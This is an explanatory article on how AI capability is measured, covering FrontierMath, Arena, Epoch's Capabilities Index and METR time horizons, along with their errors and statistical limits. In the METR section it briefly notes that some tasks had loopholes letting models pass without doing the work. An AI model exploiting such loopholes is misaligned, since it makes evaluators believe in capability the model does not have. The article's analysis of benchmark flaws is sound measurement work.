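The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for solving a problem in a way its author didn't intend. The first Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Later, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work on one problem, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

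Epoch AI says that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2025 it measured a human baseline at a competition where eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams between them solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. Because the teams had so little time per problem, their scores probably understate what good mathematicians could do in a week.

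OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the questions and answers for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from having the answers, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

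### Scores and corrections

The table follows Tier 4 from launch. The last column counts problems that any model had solved on any run.

| Date | Model | Private problems | Score | Ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | 48 | about 5% | 3 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 48 | 10% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 48 | 13% | |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 48 | 31% | 17 |
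| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 | 38% | 20 |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 83% | |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 90% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 98% | 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 41 | 100% | 41 |

GPT-6 Astra missed one problem in its scored run, but it solved the last remaining problem that every earlier model had failed. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The perfect score came at the end of September, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data.

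Tier 4 of FrontierMath fell from 48 problems to 41 because of an audit. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI had fixed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems. It fixed 123 and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and fixed 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

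Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of problems had errors. Its quality control included a second review of 35 problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. If a third of all problems were fatally flawed, that review should have found about a dozen, so an unlucky sample is an unlikely explanation and the reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Checking a research-level answer can take nearly as long as solving the problem, and few reviewers have days to spend on each one.

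The errors also distorted what the benchmark seemed to show about the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every run on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that those models would not pass 70% however many times they were run, and allowed for an error rate of 10%. Since about a third of the problems had fatal errors, much of that apparent ceiling may have been due to the errors rather than the models' limits.

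The correction also makes the jump from 38% to 83% in the table hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the old problems. In the extreme case where none of those were removed and it would also have solved all 12 corrected problems, its score on the new version would be 30 out of 41, or 73%. But GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI reran, rose only from 13% to 19.5%, and part of that rise may come from a larger token allowance. Most of the jump is therefore probably real progress, but a single trend line through both versions would be misleading.

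Smaller mistakes also matter when each problem is worth two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a faulty grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem from five model configurations. The question in one of the public problems was wrong, and several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as written.

### Problems nobody had solved

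In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that a new reasoning benchmark would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts still do better than AI (the piece is listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*). Epoch AI had already started to give up the last one with FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in January 2026, which consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer.

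Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form an algebraic structure called the Mathieu group M23. Checking a candidate is quick, but no known method could find a solution. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath*, gives contributors' guesses at how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving a problem. The guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

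The benchmark grew from 14 problems to 50 by July, but maintaining it has been difficult. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath* page. It also dropped a problem in the style of Ramsey theory, the first in the set that an AI had solved, after deciding it had never been notable enough. The mathematician who contributed that problem had planned to write up the solution for publication.

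Dividing credit between humans and AI is another problem. When a team using AI found the M23 polynomial in August, one member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first counted the solution as human. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

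Most open problems require a general proof, which a simple verifier can't check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 open conjectures whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model solves a conjecture by either proving or disproving it. However, Lean accepts only complete formal proofs, so a model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't formalise it within its budget. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none.

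### Why the same model gets different scores

A benchmark score depends on the model, its prompt, its tools, the software around it and the compute it can use. Epoch AI measured the effect of repeated attempts in October 2025 by running GPT-5 thirty-two times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% with one attempt. When a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the score rose to 39% with four attempts, 45% with sixteen and 46% with thirty-two. Scores from repeated attempts help show what a model might soon do reliably, but a user with 32 different answers and no answer key wouldn't know which to trust.

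In the same study, raising the token limit from 100,000 to a million increased the score for a single run from 25% to 29%. Only 3% of problems had hit the old limit, so some of the gain probably came from chance or from the change in the prompt, which states the limit. Tools also made a difference. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

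A model can get the same score in two runs by solving different problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems on OpenAI's website and six through Epoch AI's own software, but only four problems were solved in both runs, making eight in total.

A bigger budget can raise a score, as extra attempts can. Adamczewski and Bloom meant to limit each attempt at an Erdős problem to $300, but OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for Astra. Their software calculated costs using an older model's prices instead, and let failed attempts run to more than $540. Astra solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it in the score. Further attempts with bigger budgets and other settings brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced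 two and a half times as many solutions.

Developers choose their own test settings when they announce a model, and their results can be far above what others get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the model must work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% using the nonprofit's standard software. Both figures can be accurate, but only the second can be compared with the scores of other models run on that software.

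OpenAI and Epoch AI had earlier reported different FrontierMath scores for o3-mini. OpenAI's announcement of the model included one score of at least 25%, while Epoch AI measured 11%. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI wrote that the organization didn't know what the higher score meant and was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the model. Epoch AI later listed possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used better software or more compute, and OpenAI had tested an earlier set of 180 problems rather than 290.

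Public evaluators can at least use common settings and disclose them. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its code and logs of complete runs on the public problems. It can't publish logs for the private problems without revealing them, so readers have to trust Epoch on the runs that produce the headline scores. When Epoch corrected the wording of a Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%.

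Epoch AI's own results still have flaws. GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch's software, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the 31% record comes from that run. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, but technical failures affected 8 of its 48 attempts and generally counted as wrong answers. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

### Saturation and contamination

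A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses MMLU as an example. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough for the differences to be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 93.5%, plus any points it gained by matching wrong answers in the key.

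Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated much faster, in 14 months. The four best models now score between 90% and 100%, a spread of about four problems. But the tier still separates weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, scores 56%, and Mistral Large 4 scores 27%.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for it in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, published after Qwen's release, it reproduced none. Qwen's high scores on MATH-500 were therefore poor evidence of mathematical skill.

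Keeping questions private guards against this. Using open problems does too, but only until someone solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models tested by then could have learned the solutions in training, because their latest published knowledge cutoff was June. Later models might learn them, and Epoch AI would then have to compare those models on the 51 remaining problems.

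### Ranking models by human votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, avoids answer keys altogether. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before seeing the models' names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

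If model A has a rating of 1,500 and model B has 1,400, A should win 64% of the time. With a 20-point lead, it should win only 53% of the time. Arena's software finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, so it can compare two models even if no voter has compared them directly.

Arena's visitors keep bringing new questions, so memorised answers help less than on a fixed test. Its ratings also have no maximum. But votes measure which answers people prefer, and those aren't always correct. Visitors tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted responses, and Arena now adjusts its ratings for style.

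The best-known criticism of Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

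Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a separate test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public for over a year and that any developer could use it. It said it lists only the released version's score, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated differences between versions as luck. Developers test several versions to find out which one people really prefer. Arena also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models, but was willing to change how it chooses which models to show.

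The reply is fairly strong on luck, because new votes after release will pull an inflated rating back down. It is weaker on training data, because a developer whose models appear more often still learns more about what Arena's visitors ask. The policy also hadn't prevented confusion a few weeks before the paper came out, when Meta advertised second place on Arena for Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. When Arena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

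## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

Models released a few years apart rarely have informative scores on the same test. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Mistral 7B, a small model from September 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a math competition for strong American school students. Neither model has a score on the other's test. But GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS, so OTIS must be much harder, and GPT-5 must be far ahead of Mistral 7B.

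Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI applies the method to newer data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### How the scale works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they predict a score:

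expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

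| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model with an ECI of 150, the predicted score is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 0.59 on WeirdML and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 0.72 on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level better, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

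Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so software has to estimate them all at once. In the original version, it started every model and benchmark at zero and adjusted the numbers until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairs. The software doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any rise in capability over time isn't built into the method.

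The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions would be the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the paper's own scale, their capabilities are 1.81 and 2.65, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Ratios have no meaning on either scale, so scores of 130 and 150 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

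To get an ECI, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about where a model falls on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4, because scores that high barely rise as capability increases. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, but its ECI from all its benchmarks was 166.

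In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model. The old software found a single best value for each parameter, and Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. The new version generates thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. To compare two models, an analyst can count the sets in which one is ahead of the other.

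The Bayesian model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so the same gap between actual and predicted scores changes an AI model's ECI less on a noisy benchmark than on a consistent one. The Bayesian model assumes less noise near the ends of the score range. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should differ by about 6 points when it is 90%.

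### The pace of progress

The table shows some of the models that set a record on release, with Epoch AI's figures from 1 September 2026, before the change of method.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 133 to 138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
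| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 | 156 to 161 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Neighbouring records often have overlapping intervals, so the order of the top few models is less certain than the long-run rise. The trend for reasoning models, 14 points a year, gives a score of 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that interval, though the new method may account for part of its difference from the trend.

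Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change of pace among 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them had set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet to those 17 points, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

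With so few points, the uncertainty is large. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI didn't compare it with a smooth curve, so the pace may have picked up gradually.

The April date is odd because it falls five months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the speed-up. The fitting method may have dated the break too early. It uses two lines that have to meet, so it can only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line before the jump happens. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models, the line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress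 at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of WeirdML results. For each, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well they predicted later models. On the first three, a separate line for reasoning models did best, and it rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

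WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Its data also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed. But the three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. As Epoch AI points out, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

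The scale might give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but the simulated data had a single clean change in pace. For the real speed-up of 2024, the uncertainty interval for the date is 17 months wide, even with data to the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also combined scores on this scale with training compute to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, roughly twice the rate in its earlier study of how well models predict text.

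### Whether the points have a fixed size

The claim that progress nearly doubled assumes that a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, which the benchmark scores can't establish. On WeirdML, going from 50% to 73% takes 12.5 points, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The two gains are equal only because the equation uses that particular S-shaped curve.

Suppose someone stretched the upper half of the scale, so that recent models were further apart, and changed the shape of the curves to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which version was right. Both versions would rank the models identically, but progress could appear to speed up in one and not in the other. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same weakness. Diamond is 10, corundum is 9 and topaz is 8, and each scratches the next, but the difference in hardness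 between diamond and corundum is far larger than that between corundum and topaz.

A change of units can also make the same progress look different. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers closely track the logarithm of METR's time horizons. By their formula, a gain of 14 ECI points anywhere on the scale corresponds to tasks about nine times as long. Steady progress in ECI points is therefore exponential growth in hours, and the data don't show which is the natural unit of capability.

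One reply is that the method can't stretch the scale arbitrarily, because it uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, and a badly wrong shape would make the predictions worse. This rules out large distortions but not mild ones, since benchmark scores are noisy enough for several shapes to fit about equally well.

Another option, suggested by Ho and colleagues, is to measure gains in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which puts o1-mini half a jump above GPT-4. This is easier to picture, but "half" still depends on the curve. The ECI is more reliable for ranking models that are far apart. For example, Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5 on any version of the scale that keeps the order.

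### One ability or several

The equation gives each model a single number, which assumes that a model better at mathematics is equally better at everything else. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't true and that they chose a single number for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it still accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

Where models' scores differ from what their overall capability predicts, the differences follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than expected and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI has called this second dimension, separate from overall capability, "Claudiness".

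Epoch AI now publishes separate scales for mathematics and software engineering, and summarises the results in *Alexander Barry*, a page on the work of the head of its capabilities team. Most generations of Claude have scored above their general level on software and below it on mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general scale but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software, so the general score would have misled someone choosing a model for programming.

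People would fit a single scale even less well, because no one ranking of difficulty is right for both people and models. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but could do little more than guess at PhD-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

A statistician can give each model several abilities and let each benchmark weight them differently, but there is little data to estimate them from. With one ability per model, the paper's 1,324 scores had to determine 255 numbers, about five scores for each. With four, they would have to determine 906, about one and a half scores for each. Many different sets of abilities would then fit the scores equally well, so the statistician would need extra assumptions to choose among them, such as that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. A single scale is cruder but needs fewer such assumptions.

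### The choice of benchmarks

A model's ECI also depends on which tests go into the index. The index requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on human votes, such as Arena's. It uses its own test results along with scores from benchmark makers and AI developers. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only their best results, and that relying on these alone could bias the index.

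The software estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, shifted more, from an ECI of 135 in an early version of the index to 141 in the data from September 2026. That difference equals about five months of progress at the frontier at the current rate. The ranking as a whole seems steadier. When Epoch AI added older models for its study of the acceleration, the largest move was from 97th place to 102nd.

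The choice of benchmarks could account for part of the acceleration. People write new benchmarks to challenge the models available at the time. FrontierMath, for example, appeared two months after the first reasoning models. If newer tests focus more on mathematics and programming than older ones, and developers train hardest on those skills, then the upper part of the scale measures slightly different skills from the lower part, and models will climb it faster. That would fit the result on WeirdML, a single test on which the pace of progress didn't change. Progress on the mathematics index did speed up, but that index also combines older and newer benchmarks, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

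*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch AI planned from the start to let users choose their own set of benchmarks. This would show how much a result depends on which benchmarks are included, but it wouldn't help measure skills that no benchmark covers.

### A trial on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly in their jobs, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise to see how fast AI improves. Its author, an Epoch AI researcher, began by giving some of his own tasks to the best agents available at the time. People have to judge the results, which makes the test more subjective than a benchmark, but it can include work that no program could grade.

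In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried this with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest ECI scores.

The trial covers one small research organisation, which chose the tasks and set the standard itself, so models might do better or worse in other jobs. It also can't show progress below the pass mark, because a model that just misses gets the same grade as one that fails badly. The result doesn't contradict the ECI, which compares models with one another on benchmarks. No ECI score represents the level of a competent employee, so even a record score can't show how close a model is to replacing one.

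## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

The ECI can rank models, but it can't compare them with people. METR's time horizons can, because they measure tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's chart of horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and people often misread it.

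### How METR works out a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. Software scores every task, and partial success usually counts as failure.

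METR then times people on the tasks. Its testers had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked with the same tools as the models. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other testers. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (an ordinary average would give two and a half). Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

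Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success is fitted against the logarithm of human time, so only the ratio of human time to h matters. Going from one minute to two therefore has the same effect on the odds of success as going from one hour to two.

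Suppose a model attempts three tasks ten times each. It succeeds eight times on a task that takes people 15 minutes, five times on a one-hour task and twice on a four-hour task. A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's horizon is one hour. The table compares this model with one that has the same horizon but a steeper slope.

| Human time | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 2 |
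|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. With a slope of 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. The odds are even at an hour, 2 to 1 at half an hour, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 15 minutes. In general:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

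The imaginary model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and even a few faulty ones would ruin the result.

A model's chance of success on an individual task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

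### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so its slope was almost exactly 1. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of the paper, added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the doubling time became 207 days.

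The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon because the errors are largely shared across models. If METR's one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will hardly change.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description, the human completion time or both for another 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The table shows some of the estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals.

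| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

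The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year. METR had also switched to different testing software, but found that this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old figures for the earliest models.

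The latest results are from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time (about 110 days) is longer than January's 89 days, but METR used different tasks, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected that models would reach a month between late 2028 and early 2031.

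Even METR's staff have found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called such forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but the harder tasks make the comparison loose.

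### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates an interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample from its tasks and results and refitting the curve. If a model fails few of the tasks, the horizon depends heavily on which of the hardest ones are in the sample. The set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and none over 30 hours, so the top of the interval is an extrapolation to tasks more than twice as long as any METR had. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

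Adding long tasks takes a lot of human work. Thirty new tasks of 20 hours each, with four human attempts at each, would take 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts for the original paper. Some of those attempts would fail and provide no usable completion time. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. At the current pace of AI progress, a set with tasks twice as long would stay useful for less than four extra months.

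When tasks are scarce, a few of them can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of 2 to 4 hours came from only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. The larger set reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In March 2026, METR found that leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was generally strong at that kind of work.

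The choice of curve also matters more near the limit. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because one curve has to fit tasks of every length. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a separate mistake in its fitting method, and the correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

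The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the best models' horizons too long. METR roughly guesses that correcting for this would shorten those horizons by 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

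Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

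*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

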